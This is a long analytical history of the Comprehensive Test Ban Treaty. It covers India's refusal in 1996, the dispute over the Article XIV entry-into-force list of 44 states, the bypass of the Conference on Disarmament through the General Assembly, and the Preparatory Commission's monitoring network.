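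In September 1994, Chandra told the Conference on Disarmament that requiring only the five nuclear-weapon states to ratify before the treaty entered into force was "too limited". Requiring every member of the Conference to ratify, he said, would cause needless delay. He thought certain other countries that were "key" to the treaty's success had to be included from the outset. He did not name these countries, but Mistry concludes that India counted itself among them and expected to join. A drafter in 1994 could reasonably have thought that India would accept a clause that named it.

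### A harder line after May 1995

India has always refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, arguing that it divides the world into nuclear haves and have-nots. In April 1995 the treaty's members met to decide whether to extend it beyond its first twenty-five years, and for how long. Indian officials and analysts expected the United States to settle for a limited extension. Instead, the members extended the treaty indefinitely on 11 May, without a vote. China tested a weapon four days later, and France soon announced that it would resume testing.

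The extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty weakened India's case for disarmament. While the extension was undecided, states without nuclear weapons could ask for something in return for their agreement. Afterwards, the test ban was one of the few things the five nuclear powers still wanted from everyone else. Prime Minister P. V. Narasimha Rao said in October 1995 that the test ban offered a chance to obtain a commitment to complete nuclear disarmament. The same month, his foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, told the General Assembly that the balance of responsibilities India had wanted in the Non-Proliferation Treaty "was never honoured". *Negotiating the CTBT*, Ghose's own later account of the talks, opens with that passage.

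India's demands grew in steps. In June 1995 it proposed a ban broad enough to cover laboratory experiments, and in September it asked for a preamble that tied the test ban to disarmament. In January 1996 Arundhati Ghose, by then India's ambassador in Geneva, said that the treaty's wording must tie the ban to abolishing nuclear weapons by a fixed date. Even so, India told the Conference in March that it did not believe it needed nuclear weapons for its security.

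Then the Congress party lost power in the general election of April and May. The Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) governed for about two weeks, and Ramaker issued his first complete draft on 28 May, in the last days of its government. On 1 June a coalition called the United Front took over with only a third of the seats in Parliament. It had been in office for less than three weeks when India gave its answer.

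### The refusal of 20 June and the withdrawal of 26 June

The records of the Conference on Disarmament contain the full text of Ghose's speech of 20 June. She said that the draft prohibited too little and contained no real commitment to disarmament, and that the nuclear-weapon states evidently meant to keep relying on their weapons. India's security had therefore become "a key factor" in its decision. She said that countries around India were continuing their weapon programmes "either openly or in a clandestine manner", referring to China and Pakistan. India would not accept restraints on its capability while others refused to commit to eliminating theirs, so it could not subscribe to the treaty "in its present form".

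She then turned to suggestions that the treaty might require India's ratification to enter into force. She said India would not accept any wording "which would affect our sovereign right to decide" whether to join.

On 26 June India withdrew its monitoring stations from the International Monitoring System. Under the draft of 28 May, only states that hosted certain parts of that system had to ratify. Mistry therefore reads the withdrawal as an attempt to get off the list, which would have allowed the treaty to enter into force without India. The list of 44 states that Ramaker tabled two days later did not depend on which states hosted stations, so India could not get off it by withdrawing its own.

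India's language hardened over the summer. In June Ghose had rejected the treaty in its present form, which left room for a different text. In September, on the day of the General Assembly's vote, she said that India would never sign "this unequal Treaty". She was speaking at the Assembly's 125th plenary meeting, which the United Nations' *General Assembly official records, 50th session* (1996) date to 10 September. Sources differ on her next words, but the three versions all rule out signing later. Mistry has "not now, not later", and other accounts have "not now, nor later". *After the CTB... India's intentions*, a 1997 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, paraphrases her as refusing to sign "then--or later".

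### The missing disarmament timetable

India's oldest objection was that the treaty asked the five nuclear-weapon states to give up explosions but not weapons. Its diplomats gave different accounts of what more India wanted, so the extent of its demand is hard to establish. In January India had proposed that the parties commit to abolishing nuclear weapons within ten years. On 20 August Ghose denied that India had sought "a specific time-frame", according to the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Seven Hundred and Forty-Sixth Plenary Meeting* (1996). She said India had wanted a commitment to negotiate, preferably in the treaty's binding articles, because governments had ignored such promises in the preambles of other treaties. Ten days later Prakash Shah, India's ambassador to the United Nations in New York, told reporters that India had asked only for an undated commitment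 in the preamble.

India's position may have softened as the talks went on, or Shah may have made it sound milder than it was. Either way, a negotiator looking for a compromise in June would have had trouble working out the least India would accept.

India's objection was a real one, and other states shared it. On 27 June thirteen non-aligned states proposed a preamble calling for negotiations on eliminating nuclear weapons within agreed time-frames, but Britain, France and the United States rejected it. On 8 July the International Court of Justice advised that the nuclear-weapon states had a duty to pursue disarmament negotiations and bring them to a conclusion. The Court set no date, but its opinion supported India's view that the five nuclear-weapon states were obliged to do more than have good intentions.

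Most of the non-aligned states that shared this objection signed anyway. They accepted a weak preamble because they thought a ban on explosions was worth having by itself. John Holum, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, had said in January that making the test ban wait for a disarmament timetable was "a sure way to fail at both".

Nobody found out whether a smaller concession would have satisfied India. Rebecca Johnson's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (Acronym Institute, 1997) records that the Western nuclear powers saw India's demand for a timetable as preparation for refusing the treaty, and barely engaged with it. Only one of India's January proposals got into the treaty, a requirement that review conferences also check progress towards the aims in the preamble.

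### Testing without explosions

India also objected that the nuclear-weapon states could keep developing weapons in their laboratories. In a subcritical experiment, scientists use conventional explosives to compress nuclear material but stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. The results help them check old warheads and improve the computer models that predict how a weapon will behave. Outlook India's *The scope of CTBT* reported that India wanted to remove the word "explosion" from the ban so that the ban would cover these experiments and even computer simulation.

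Ghose argued that states would use simulation, subcritical experiments and laser research to develop a new generation of weapons without explosions. She compared the treaty to the 1963 ban, which had driven testing underground rather than ending it. The comparison has some force, because the five recognized nuclear powers had carried out about two thousand tests and could use the results in their models, while India had data from one. A ban on explosions would have preserved that advantage.

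Holum, however, listed projects that the five could not confidently pursue without explosions, including an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear blast. The larger problem with India's proposal was verification. A seismic network can detect an explosion from thousands of kilometres away, but it cannot detect work done in a laboratory or on a computer. Policing such a ban would have required constant observation of weapons laboratories and possible test sites, which most governments would have refused. India had itself asked for an "effective and verifiable" treaty in 1993, but by 1996 it was arguing that the limits of verification should not restrict the prohibition.

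Mistry reports that Indian negotiators felt the balance between scope and verification had been lost by early 1996, and that they had too few people to pursue both. This may explain the change, but it does not make the proposal workable, because a ban that nobody could check would have given India little assurance about China, the neighbour whose arsenal worried it most.

### National security

Ghose's national security argument was new in June. Mistry doubts the argument because India's relations with China had improved. The two countries had agreed in 1993 to respect the line separating their forces along the disputed border, and China had promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. India had also joined the 1963 ban, at a time when it had much more reason to fear the Chinese army.

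He may dismiss the argument too quickly. China had no nuclear weapons in 1963, but it tested one on 8 June 1996, twelve days before Ghose spoke, and had announced one more test before it would stop. India also believed that China was helping Pakistan with nuclear and missile technology. India had tested only once, in 1974, and could reasonably worry about giving up testing for good while its larger neighbour finished a series of tests.

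But India was not necessarily safer outside the treaty. General K. Sundarji, a former chief of the Indian army, wrote that even a flawed test ban would be in India's interest, because it would halt the development of other countries' programmes, including China's and Pakistan's. Whether that was worth losing the chance to catch up depended on how advanced an arsenal India wanted. A simple fission bomb needs hardly any testing, but a hydrogen bomb needs a good deal. Ghose's insistence on accepting no restraint on India's capability suggests that her government did not want to decide in 1996 how advanced its arsenal should be.

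### Was the clause coercive?

Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates obligations for a state that has not joined it only if that state accepts them expressly and in writing. Article XIV did not change this rule. If India never ratified, the treaty would place no duty on it, however many other governments ratified. The article only postponed those other governments' obligations.

Ramaker formally assured India that the article did not affect any state's sovereign right to decide whether to sign and ratify, and that it imposed no legal obligation on a state outside the treaty. India also feared that the conference in paragraph 2 might lead to sanctions. Ramaker said that the wording did not refer to the enforcement measures that the UN Security Council can order under Chapter VII of the UN Charter.

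Warren Christopher, the American secretary of state, wrote to India on 8 August that the United States did not read the article as allowing sanctions, and offered to put this in a formal exchange of notes. Inder Gujral, the Indian foreign minister, replied that one government's promise could not settle the meaning of a multilateral treaty.

On 30 August, Shah said that the clause denied India its right of consent and contained "an element of implied coercion" (United Nations, *Press Conference by Permanent Representative of India*, 1996). When a reporter asked what he meant, Shah answered that every country has the right to decide whether to sign a treaty, but that this draft would not become a treaty unless 44 countries, including India, signed it.

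This is a weak legal argument, because India kept its right to refuse and the clause made its refusal more powerful. Shah conceded as much when he complained at the same press conference that the negotiators had given 44 countries "an unwanted veto". The law on coercion does not help India much either. The Vienna Convention makes a treaty void if a state was coerced into it by the threat or use of force contrary to the UN Charter, but the governments that drew it up condemned political and economic pressure only in a separate declaration.

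Shah's complaint did, however, accurately describe the clause's purpose. The British plan to make isolation unbearable for India could work only if the clause put pressure on India. Ramaker's assurances about sovereignty and sanctions were correct, but they did not address this pressure, which would come from other governments blaming India.

India's account of the timing was less accurate. Ghose and Shah both said that the article had been changed after India announced its refusal, to impose the treaty on India. But India was already among the 37 states in the draft of 28 May, and Ghose had objected to India's ratification being a condition in her speech on 20 June. The change on 28 June removed the way out that India had tried to create two days earlier. India's suspicion was understandable, but the change does not prove that Ramaker meant to trap India. He had other reasons to abandon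 the list of station hosts, which most delegations disliked.

Ghose also said that such a provision had "no parallel". The Non-Proliferation Treaty had named the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union as states that must ratify, so the practice was not new. But those three governments had promoted the treaty and wanted to join. Mistry points out that some treaties do require certain states to take part, but only when those states agree to it. The test-ban treaty was unusual because its drafters named a state that had just refused to take part.

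### Four explanations

In 1996, India refused to join the treaty and also blocked the text in the Conference on Disarmament. These were separate decisions, and an explanation of one may not account for the other.

India's principled disarmament policy explains much of its refusal to join. India had criticised the division between nuclear haves and have-nots since the 1960s, and it had stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty despite the disadvantages. But it already held this principle in 1993 and 1994, when it supported the talks without making disarmament a condition. Munir Akram, Pakistan's ambassador, pointed this out to the Conference on Disarmament in August 1996, calling India's demand for a disarmament commitment "a transparent device to avoid a commitment to a nuclear-test-ban treaty". Pakistan was India's rival and had its own reasons to say so, but India had been inconsistent.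 The 1995 extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty partly explains the change, because India then lost hope of getting a disarmament commitment from the five nuclear-weapon states except through the test-ban treaty.

India may have refused to sign because it wanted to keep the option of testing. This explanation fits its statement of 20 June, and its tests in May 1998 make it more persuasive, although a different government ordered them. All the main political parties wanted to keep the nuclear option, even those that did not want to build weapons openly. But this wish does not explain why India blocked the treaty, because a state outside a test ban remains legally free to test. India could have kept its option by letting the others go ahead without it.

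Mistry attributes India's refusal mainly to domestic politics. He argues that officials and security analysts who opposed the treaty supplied the press with hostile material, opposition politicians quoted the press in Parliament, and governments without a secure majority then backed down. He compares five periods. A strong government under Nehru joined the partial test ban in 1963, and a majority Congress government supported a comprehensive ban in 1994. Weaker governments stepped up the nuclear programme in the mid-1960s, stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1967–68, and refused the comprehensive ban in 1996. He thinks India could have signed the treaty if it had been ready in 1994 or early 1995.

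The pattern is suggestive, but there are only five cases, and other things changed between them. China became a nuclear power in 1964, just as India's governments became weaker. India's position also began to harden in June 1995, almost a year before the election and under a government with a majority. Mistry answers that this government was already preparing for the campaign. That may be right, but it stretches the theory to cover strong governments as well.

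His analysis of the Indian press reproduces seven headlines about the treaty from four English-language newspapers. Four of the headlines were about American pressure, blackmail or a threat to sovereignty, and only one suggested that India should think again. He found that the papers rarely mentioned that Russia, Britain and China, rather than the United States, had insisted on the clause. None of the articles he studied recalled that India had supported the treaty in 1993 and 1994.

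But all seven headlines date from between 23 July and 12 September, so they cannot have influenced the refusal of 20 June. They show what happened after the list of 44 appeared, and Mistry himself says that the dispute over sovereignty produced the most intense rhetoric against the treaty. In the lower house on 2 August, one member complained that America did not want India to become a strong nation (Parliament of India, 1996). The clause had turned a technical argument about scope and preambles into a dispute about national independence, and no minority government could risk being seen to lose it.

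The best explanation for India's refusal to join in 1996 is therefore a combination of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's extension, the wish to keep the nuclear option and a weak government. The clause mostly explains why India went further and blocked the text. It also made it harder for India to sign later, because any government that signed would seem to have given in.

### Whether India would have let the treaty through

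Johnson thinks India would have stood aside if the treaty had not depended on it. In the Acronym Institute account, she reads the speech of 20 June as a signal that India would block the text only if the clause bound it. The speech supports this reading less clearly than she suggests, because Ghose ruled out any wording that affected India's right to decide but did not promise to let a different text pass.

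Better evidence came on 8 August, when Ghose proposed replacing Article XIV with the Chemical Weapons Convention's threshold of 65 ratifications. Shah said that this would have allowed the "flawed text" to become the test-ban treaty in due course. Mistry reports that Shah told the General Assembly on 9 September that India would have let the treaty go forward without the provision. India's withdrawal of its monitoring stations in June also fits this account, since it would have taken India off the list of states that had to ratify without stopping the others from going ahead.

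RFE/RL (1996) reported that on 20 August Stephen Ledogar, the American negotiator, called India "insincere" and said it opposed the test ban just to keep its nuclear option. He may have been right about the motive, but India did not need to block the treaty to keep that option, because it could have stayed out.

A more cynical reading than Ledogar's is that India may have preferred that the treaty never take effect, because a treaty in force, with inspectors and most of the world as members, would have made any Indian test much more embarrassing. The list of 44 let India prevent that. On this reading, India could safely offer 65 ratifications because it knew that others would refuse. Akram told the Conference that changing the condition in Article XIV would "destroy the consensus on the treaty", and Russia, China and Britain had also rejected every looser clause.

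The other governments could have tested India's sincerity by accepting the offer. If India had then blocked the text anyway, it would have lost the argument about sovereignty that united its politicians. Gujral complained that the other governments agreed to reopen the supposedly final text in July to satisfy China on inspections, but would not reopen it for India. The United States did not want to unsettle what had already been agreed, and four states insisted on keeping the clause.

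India would probably have let the treaty go ahead in late June if Ramaker's text had left it off the list. By mid-August this was less certain, because the treaty itself had become so unpopular in India. India's silence alone would not have been enough to get a treaty adopted, because Pakistan wanted India bound and could also block it.

### The warnings the drafters had

Some evidence pointed the wrong way. Chandra's remarks about "key" countries in 1994 suggested that India would join. So did India's vote in December 1995 for the General Assembly resolution that asked for a finished treaty by the following September. A drafter who relied on these would have missed a series of later signs:

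- **June 1995:** India proposed a prohibition that no monitoring system could verify, after two years of asking for a verifiable treaty.
- **December 1995:** The *New York Times* reported that India was preparing a nuclear test. The government denied it, but there was activity at the site of the 1974 explosion.
- **Early 1996:** Outlook India's *India Spells Out Its Terms* described a statement by Ghose as "unusually forthright" and said that it set out India's reservations clearly for the first time.
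- **February 1996:** When Iran and Australia tabled model treaties that listed India among the states that must ratify, Ghose dismissed them as no more than "national positions".
- **April to June 1996:** The BJP campaigned on a promise to exercise the nuclear option. The United Front's first policy statement, on 5 June, said that India would keep the option until all states disarmed.
- **20 June 1996:** Ghose said that India would not join and objected to being made a condition.
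- **26 June 1996:** India withdrew its stations, and that evening it alone rejected the clause in the May draft.

The signs before April 1996 were ambiguous, because governments often make large demands that they plan to trade away later. The party statements that spring were harder to dismiss, since they showed that a change of government would not change the policy. From 20 June, India's position was clear. Ramaker had only eight days left to finish the text, which was little time to redesign the clause, but he had not yet tabled the list.

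Drafters who name a reluctant state can also ask what would persuade it. Mistry compares India with Ukraine, whose politicians had treated the Soviet warheads left on its territory as a matter of sovereignty. Ukraine gave them up after the West offered hundreds of millions of dollars in aid and Russia offered debt relief and promises about Ukraine's borders. Nobody made India a comparable offer before the vote, although India had not asked for one. According to the United Nations' *Press Conference Sponsored by India* (1996), a reporter asked Shah after the vote about reports that some governments would help India with its nuclear security concerns. Shah said he had seen a statement by President Clinton to that effect.

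The governments that insisted on the clause were counting on isolation to change India's mind. By then, India had stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty for twenty-eight years, while almost every other country joined.

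## Adopting the text over India's objection: Geneva and New York, August and September 1996

When the Conference on Disarmament reconvened on 29 July 1996, India had already rejected Ramaker's treaty text, and little time remained before the General Assembly's September deadline for a finished treaty. China obtained a change to the text, India asked for one and was refused, and India then vetoed the text in Geneva. The Assembly adopted it six weeks after the Conference had reconvened.

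### The concession to China

In July the United States had persuaded Russia, Britain, France and others to declare the June text final. China still objected to the rule for approving on-site inspections. A party that suspects a nuclear explosion may ask for inspectors to search the area, and the 51 members of the Executive Council vote on whether to send them. The June text required a simple majority of 26 votes, but China wanted two-thirds, or 34.

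According to the Acronym Institute, China calculated that it needed a threshold of at least 30 votes so that the United States and its allies could not approve an inspection request by themselves, whatever the evidence. The Americans had refused to go above a simple majority, and thought that requiring any vote before an inspection was already too strict. They gave way because China's signature seemed to depend on it.

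On 9 August Ramaker told the negotiating committee that there was "still room for further convergence" in one area. He proposed changing one sentence of Article IV so that an inspection would need "at least 30 affirmative votes", and issued the amended text on 14 August. The committee's report to the Conference on Disarmament shows that he lost no support by making the change. Pakistan, which had also wanted a two-thirds majority, accepted 30 as a compromise, and Brazil thought the new wording would broaden support for the treaty.

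### Why India's request failed

On 8 August, the day before Ramaker announced the change for China, India asked for its own change, that the treaty enter into force after any 65 ratifications, as the Chemical Weapons Convention did. UNIDIR's history notes that Ghose had apparently dropped India's earlier demand to tie entry into force to a disarmament timetable. She also warned that India would block the text if the entry-into-force clause still included India.

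Several governments would have welcomed a looser clause. Nigeria had long wanted to require only a simple number of ratifications, Canada warned that the clause might cause "a prolonged and serious delay", and Belgium would have let the treaty take effect as soon as states signed it. But Pakistan, which still opposed any change, told the committee that this was an "all or nothing" treaty, because if one state capable of testing kept the right to test, the others would keep it too. Russia warned that it would seek its own improvements if anyone reopened the text.

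India resented that its request was treated differently from China's, but China was offering to sign, while India was offering only to let others go ahead. The Western nuclear powers had already refused to discuss stronger disarmament language in the preamble unless India committed to signing. By that standard India's offer was worth little, and accepting it might have lost the support of Pakistan, Russia, China or Britain.

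The standard was too narrow, because India could block the treaty's entry into force as well as its adoption. India's offer would have removed both obstacles, and the obstacle to entry into force would last much longer than the one to adoption.

### What India blocked, and when

India blocked the text in the negotiating committee, before it reached the full Conference. Ghose announced on 13 August that India would not let the text through. She then told the committee that India could not accept it as the treaty they had set out to negotiate, or agree to send it to the Conference "in any form", even as an attachment recording that there was no agreement. She blamed Article XIV for India's refusal to send the text on. She said the governments most eager for the treaty to enter into force early had ensured that "with the current language, it will never do so".

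Some governments tried to avert the veto by assuring India that it could stay outside the treaty if it let the text go to New York. Akram complained that these assurances had only emboldened India. They also did not address India's objection to making the treaty's entry into force depend on its ratification.

The committee could therefore agree only on a report without the treaty attached. Ledogar, the American negotiator, recalled that the report's last two sentences took four hours to draft. They record that the committee reached no consensus "either on the text or on the action proposed".

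Sources disagree about what happened next. UNIDIR's history has the report going to the Conference on 19 August and India preventing its adoption. The official records give a different sequence:

| Date | Body | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 August | Negotiating committee | Approve the treaty text, or pass it to the Conference | Blocked by India |
| 16 August | Negotiating committee | Approve a report without the text | Approved |
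| 20 August | Full Conference | Adopt that report | Adopted without objection |
| 22 August | Full Conference | Send that report to the General Assembly at once | Blocked by India and Iran |

According to the Conference on Disarmament's record for 20 August, the president asked whether the Conference adopted the report, saw no objection and declared it adopted. Ghose had said minutes earlier that India would not let the treaty text go to the General Assembly in any form, but she did not oppose the report.

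### Iran's objections on 22 August

Two days later the Conference argued for most of a day about whether to send the General Assembly a report that said only that there was no agreement (Conference on Disarmament, *Final Record of the Seven Hundred and Forty-Seventh Plenary Meeting*, 1996). The president, Ludwik Dembinski of Poland, had drafted the short special report under rule 43 of the Conference's rules of procedure. Sirous Nasseri, the Iranian ambassador, replied that rule 44 required members to receive such drafts at least two weeks before adopting them. He also thought that rushing a report of failure to the Assembly would set a bad precedent, and he wanted to know when the supporters planned to hold a signing ceremony.

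Germany's ambassador said that, as far as he could remember, nobody had ever invoked rule 44. Akram then proposed a single sentence that avoided both rules and had the Conference transmit the report immediately. Nasseri was willing to consider it, but said that because of a holiday he could not get instructions from Tehran in time for a decision that afternoon. Ghose argued that the Assembly had asked for a treaty text, that the Conference had none to recommend, and that the report could go to New York later in the usual annual report. Consultations that afternoon failed. Egypt suggested that Dembinski send the report with a personal letter, and India refused that too.

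Iran also had objections to the treaty itself. It had asked the committee for three changes:

- The preamble should call for a phased programme of nuclear disarmament with agreed time-frames.
- Requests for inspections should rest mainly on the International Monitoring System, with governments' own intelligence only as a supplement.
- Israel should move from the Middle East and South Asia group, one of the six regional groups that fill the Executive Council, to the group for North America and Western Europe.

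Iran called these small changes, but Israel told the Conference that its place in the regional groups was one of its main reasons for supporting the treaty, and that it would reconsider its position if anyone changed the list. The treaty could not take effect without Israel either, so Ramaker could not satisfy Iran on this point without risking Israel's support.

India gained little by blocking the report. The document contained India's objections and those of many other non-aligned states, and Egypt wanted the Assembly to read them before it considered the treaty. The veto also let supporters of the treaty argue that the Conference was paralysed and that they had to take the treaty elsewhere.

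### Belgium's paper and Australia's resolution

Richard Starr, the Australian ambassador, had said that morning that Australia would work with "friends of the CTBT" to have the Assembly endorse the text. Just before the meeting closed, Baron Alain Guillaume of Belgium gave a speech thanking his colleagues. He ended by saying that his government was willing to sponsor the draft treaty and asking Dembinski to circulate it as an official document of the Conference. Members can have papers circulated in their own name without anyone's consent. Dembinski thanked him and moved on before anyone objected.

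According to UNIDIR's history, Guillaume's request took the non-Western delegations by surprise, but the Western governments had probably coordinated it. The American, Russian and French ambassadors had told the meeting, in almost the same words, that further attempts to amend the text would not bring consensus closer. Guillaume introduced his request with nearly the same sentence.

Belgium (1996) transmitted the treaty in a letter that became document CD/1427. The Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Seven Hundred and Forty-Eighth Plenary Meeting* (1996) records Ghose's protest a week later. She said a delegation could circulate anything as its national position, even "a week-old newspaper, a fairy story", but the committee had specifically agreed not to pass on this text. She added that a "procedural manoeuvre" could not give it a higher status. She was right about its status,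 since CD/1427 was formally a Belgian paper and the Conference had not approved it. But the General Assembly could act without the Conference's approval if it had a text and a member willing to propose it.

Australia took that step the same day, 22 August, when Richard Butler, its ambassador in New York, wrote to the president of the General Assembly asking for a meeting from 9 September. He did not need a new mandate, because the Assembly had said in December 1995 that it was ready to resume its current session to endorse a test-ban treaty. Australia had the Belgian paper reissued as a General Assembly document, A/50/1027, and proposed a resolution adopting the treaty in that paper.

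Butler defended the move at the UN General Assembly's *123rd plenary meeting* (1996). He said that the Conference took political guidance from the Assembly and reported to it, and that it would be "political nonsense" if a smaller body could stop the Assembly from acting. He also said that the text was identical to the one negotiated in Geneva and that the procedure set no precedent. China supported the resolution but also rejected any precedent, because it did not want to weaken a consensus rule that protected it as well.

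Butler overstated when he said that every other member of the Conference had agreed to the treaty, since Iran had told the committee in August that it could not support the text. Butler also said that Australia respected India's right to its own view, but could not accept "seeking to prevent others from acting on theirs". That was a fair complaint about India's veto in Geneva, but the treaty he was introducing also gave India the power to block its entry into force.

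### The vote of 10 September

The resolution had 126 sponsors when Butler introduced it, more than two-thirds of the Assembly's 185 members. India had submitted amendments to the preamble, the scope of the ban and Article XIV, but the amendments had no chance of passing with so many sponsors against any change, and India gave them up.

The Assembly voted the next afternoon. The United Nations roll call gives the result:

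- **In favour:** 158 states.
- **Against:** Bhutan, India and Libya.
- **Abstaining:** Cuba, Lebanon, Mauritius, Syria and Tanzania.
- **Not voting:** 19 states, including North Korea and Iraq.

Libya and the states that abstained complained about how the negotiations had been conducted and about the regional group in which the treaty placed Israel. Some of the 19 states that did not vote had lost the right to do so because they owed the United Nations money. They included São Tomé and Príncipe, which had sponsored the resolution.

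Of the 44 states whose ratification the treaty requires, 41 voted for it. The exceptions were India, North Korea and Switzerland, which was not yet a UN member. Of today's nine holdouts, all but India and North Korea voted in favour. Drafters should therefore be wary of treating a large vote as a sign that ratifications will follow. The resolution, reproduced in the UN General Assembly's *CTBT Resolution Adopted by the United Nations General Assembly* (1996), adopted the text and called on states to sign it and become parties, but a government could vote for the resolution without doing either.

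### What the manoeuvre achieved and what it cost

Without the Belgian and Australian steps, the text negotiated over two and a half years would have stayed in the committee. The treaty opened for signature on 24 September, and more than 70 states signed within a week, including all five nuclear-weapon states, Israel and Iran. Further talks in Geneva might have produced a better clause, but they might also have lost the support of China, which had only just stopped testing.

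Bypassing the Conference did it some harm. Ghose warned that the episode was "bound to affect future negotiations", and some non-aligned states that voted for the treaty also disliked the way it had reached New York. The Conference has not concluded a treaty since, but the bypass can explain only a little of that, because members have also disagreed seriously on other issues, notably a ban on producing material for bombs.

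The larger drawback was that the Assembly adopted Article XIV unchanged. The consensus rule did not apply in New York, so a majority could have replaced the list of 44 states with India's proposed threshold of 65 ratifications. The sponsors had strong reasons not to try. Australia's case for bypassing the Conference depended on using the text negotiated there, and the states that had insisted on the clause might have refused to sign a different treaty. The sponsors therefore chose a treaty that all five nuclear-weapon states would sign, rather than one that could take effect without India. After the vote, Ghose told the Assembly that as long as the text contained Article XIV, the treaty would "never enter into force".

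The Conference's rules let India block adoption of the treaty, so the other governments could get around that veto by taking the text to a body that votes. But the treaty's entry-into-force clause gave India a second veto, which a majority in New York could override only by changing the clause.

The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates sales of conventional weapons, shows that taking a blocked text to the General Assembly can work when the treaty doesn't name the states that must ratify it. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the treaty in March 2013 at a UN conference that required consensus, and the Assembly adopted it by vote a few days later. It needed ratification by any 50 states, and it took effect in December 2014 without the three that had blocked it.

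Drafters who are about to outvote a state should therefore check whether their treaty can take effect without it. If it cannot, they will later need the cooperation of a government they have just defeated in public. They should make any change to the entry-into-force clause before the vote, because changing it later could mean reopening a text that other governments have signed.

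## Operating before entry into force: what the test-ban treaty does and cannot do

The General Assembly had adopted a treaty that could not take effect without India, but the states that signed it began building its verification system. On 19 November 1996 they set up the Preparatory Commission, and its secretariat started work in Vienna the following March. The Commission now runs a worldwide network that detects nuclear explosions, but it has no power to send inspectors to the site of one.

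### A commission of signatories

A treaty that is not in force cannot create an organisation, so the signatories created the Commission by a separate resolution. They started early because Article IV requires the verification system to be ready when the treaty takes effect, and a network of more than 300 facilities takes many years to build. According to CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025), the Commission's mandate is to prepare the whole system, run the stations and their data centre provisionally, and prepare for the first conference of the parties.

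Any state that signs the treaty becomes a member of the Commission, whether or not it ratifies. When the signatories founded the Commission, only Fiji had ratified, so a body restricted to ratifiers would have had one member. Today the rule makes members of the six holdouts that have signed, including the United States, China and Russia, so they owe the Commission dues and are entitled to its data. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed and are not members.

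Members pay for the Commission through annual assessed contributions. Its budgets from 1997 to 2025 totaled about $3.1 billion, of which roughly 80% went to verification. The 2025 budget was $139.3 million. A member that falls too far behind on its payments loses its vote, as the United States did in 2007. The Washington Times (2007) reported that Congress had approved a $14 million payment that would have prevented the suspension, but that the money did not reach Vienna in time.

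The Commission also needs the cooperation of the 89 states that host its facilities. According to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), 50 of them have signed agreements on matters such as tax and customs exemptions for equipment, and 42 of these agreements are in force. The Commission has to settle such matters case by case with the other hosts.

### How much of the network is running

The complete International Monitoring System will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories. By the end of 2025, the Commission had certified 307 of these 337 facilities, or 91%, as meeting its technical standards. Certified stations sometimes break down or lose their connection, so the table also gives data availability, the share of expected data that the stations supplied.

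| Facility | What it detects | Planned | Certified, end of 2025 | Data availability, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | Waves through the ground | 50 | 45 | 88% |
| Auxiliary seismic | The same, to refine a location | 120 | 110 | 84% |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound in the oceans | 11 | 11 | 85% |
| Infrasound | Very low-frequency sound in the air | 60 | 54 | 98% |
| Radionuclide stations | Radioactive particles and gases | 80 | 73 | 96% for particles |
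| Radionuclide laboratories | Radioactivity in samples from the stations | 16 | 14 | n/a |

Another eight stations were installed and awaiting certification, and work had not started on thirteen. Some of the holdouts are still adding to the network. The Commission certified an infrasound station in China in 2025, and in April 2026 the CTBTO announced that the United States was close to completing its share with a station in Antarctica.

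Seismic stations can show that something exploded underground, but not that the explosion was nuclear. Analysts need radioactive material to confirm that. The rock may trap radioactive particles from an underground test, while gases such as xenon can seep out through cracks. The network is least complete in detecting these gases, since the Commission had certified only 26 of the 40 planned systems.

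The stations send their data to the International Data Centre in Vienna, where analysts locate events and publish bulletins for the signatories. Each government decides for itself whether an event was a nuclear test. In principle, a small state with few seismologists of its own can therefore check an accusation made by a large one, but 34 signatories had no access to the data in 2025.

### North Korea's six tests

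The network has detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. The first, on 9 October 2006, had a seismic magnitude of 4.08, and 22 stations recorded it. The sixth, on 3 September 2017, had a magnitude of 6.07, and 189 stations recorded it. A difference of two units means the ground moved about a hundred times as much. CTBTO attributes the higher count partly to the larger explosion and partly to the growth of the network between the two tests.

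More recordings also let analysts locate explosions more precisely. In 2006 they could place the explosion only within an area of 880 square kilometres, but by 2017 the area was down to 109. The treaty limits an on-site inspection to 1,000 square kilometres, so even the 2006 estimate would have been just precise enough to guide an inspection.

Two weeks after North Korea's 2006 test, a station at Yellowknife in northern Canada picked up traces of radioactive xenon, an impressive result for a network that was far from finished. However, North Korea announced its tests and made no serious attempt to muffle them, so their detection is only weak evidence of how well the network would detect a small test that a state was trying to hide.

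### What has to wait for entry into force

Under Article IV, a party that suspects a test may ask another party for an explanation, which is due within 48 hours, and may also request an on-site inspection. The Executive Council then has 96 hours to decide, and if 30 members agree, a team must reach the country within six days of the request. The inspected state cannot refuse the team entry.

None of this is available yet. There is no Council to receive a request, because only parties can elect one and the treaty has no parties until it takes effect. The Commission can publish what its stations recorded, but it can't require a government to explain an event.

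The Commission has, however, prepared for inspections. It keeps a roster of about 240 trained "surrogate inspectors" and has held large field exercises in Kazakhstan in 2008, Jordan in 2014 and Namibia in November 2026. Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026), an interview with the Commission's head, Robert Floyd, describes the Namibian exercise. About 250 experts from more than 60 countries took part, including Russians. Some acted as inspectors and others as the inspected state or the governments that had requested the inspection. The organisers planted physical evidence for the inspectors to find, but no nuclear material.

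The treaty's ban on nuclear explosions, in Article I, is not yet binding. This makes little difference for most of the 179 states that have ratified, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty already forbids them to acquire nuclear explosives. It matters for the states that have nuclear weapons. Until the test-ban treaty takes effect, their main legal restraint under it is a much weaker duty that comes from signing.

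### Whether signatories are bound not to test

That duty, not to defeat a treaty's object and purpose, comes from Article 18 of the Vienna Convention. Arms Control Association's *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats* quotes the article, which has a separate limit for each of two groups:

- **States that have signed but not ratified** have the duty until they make clear that they do not intend to become parties.
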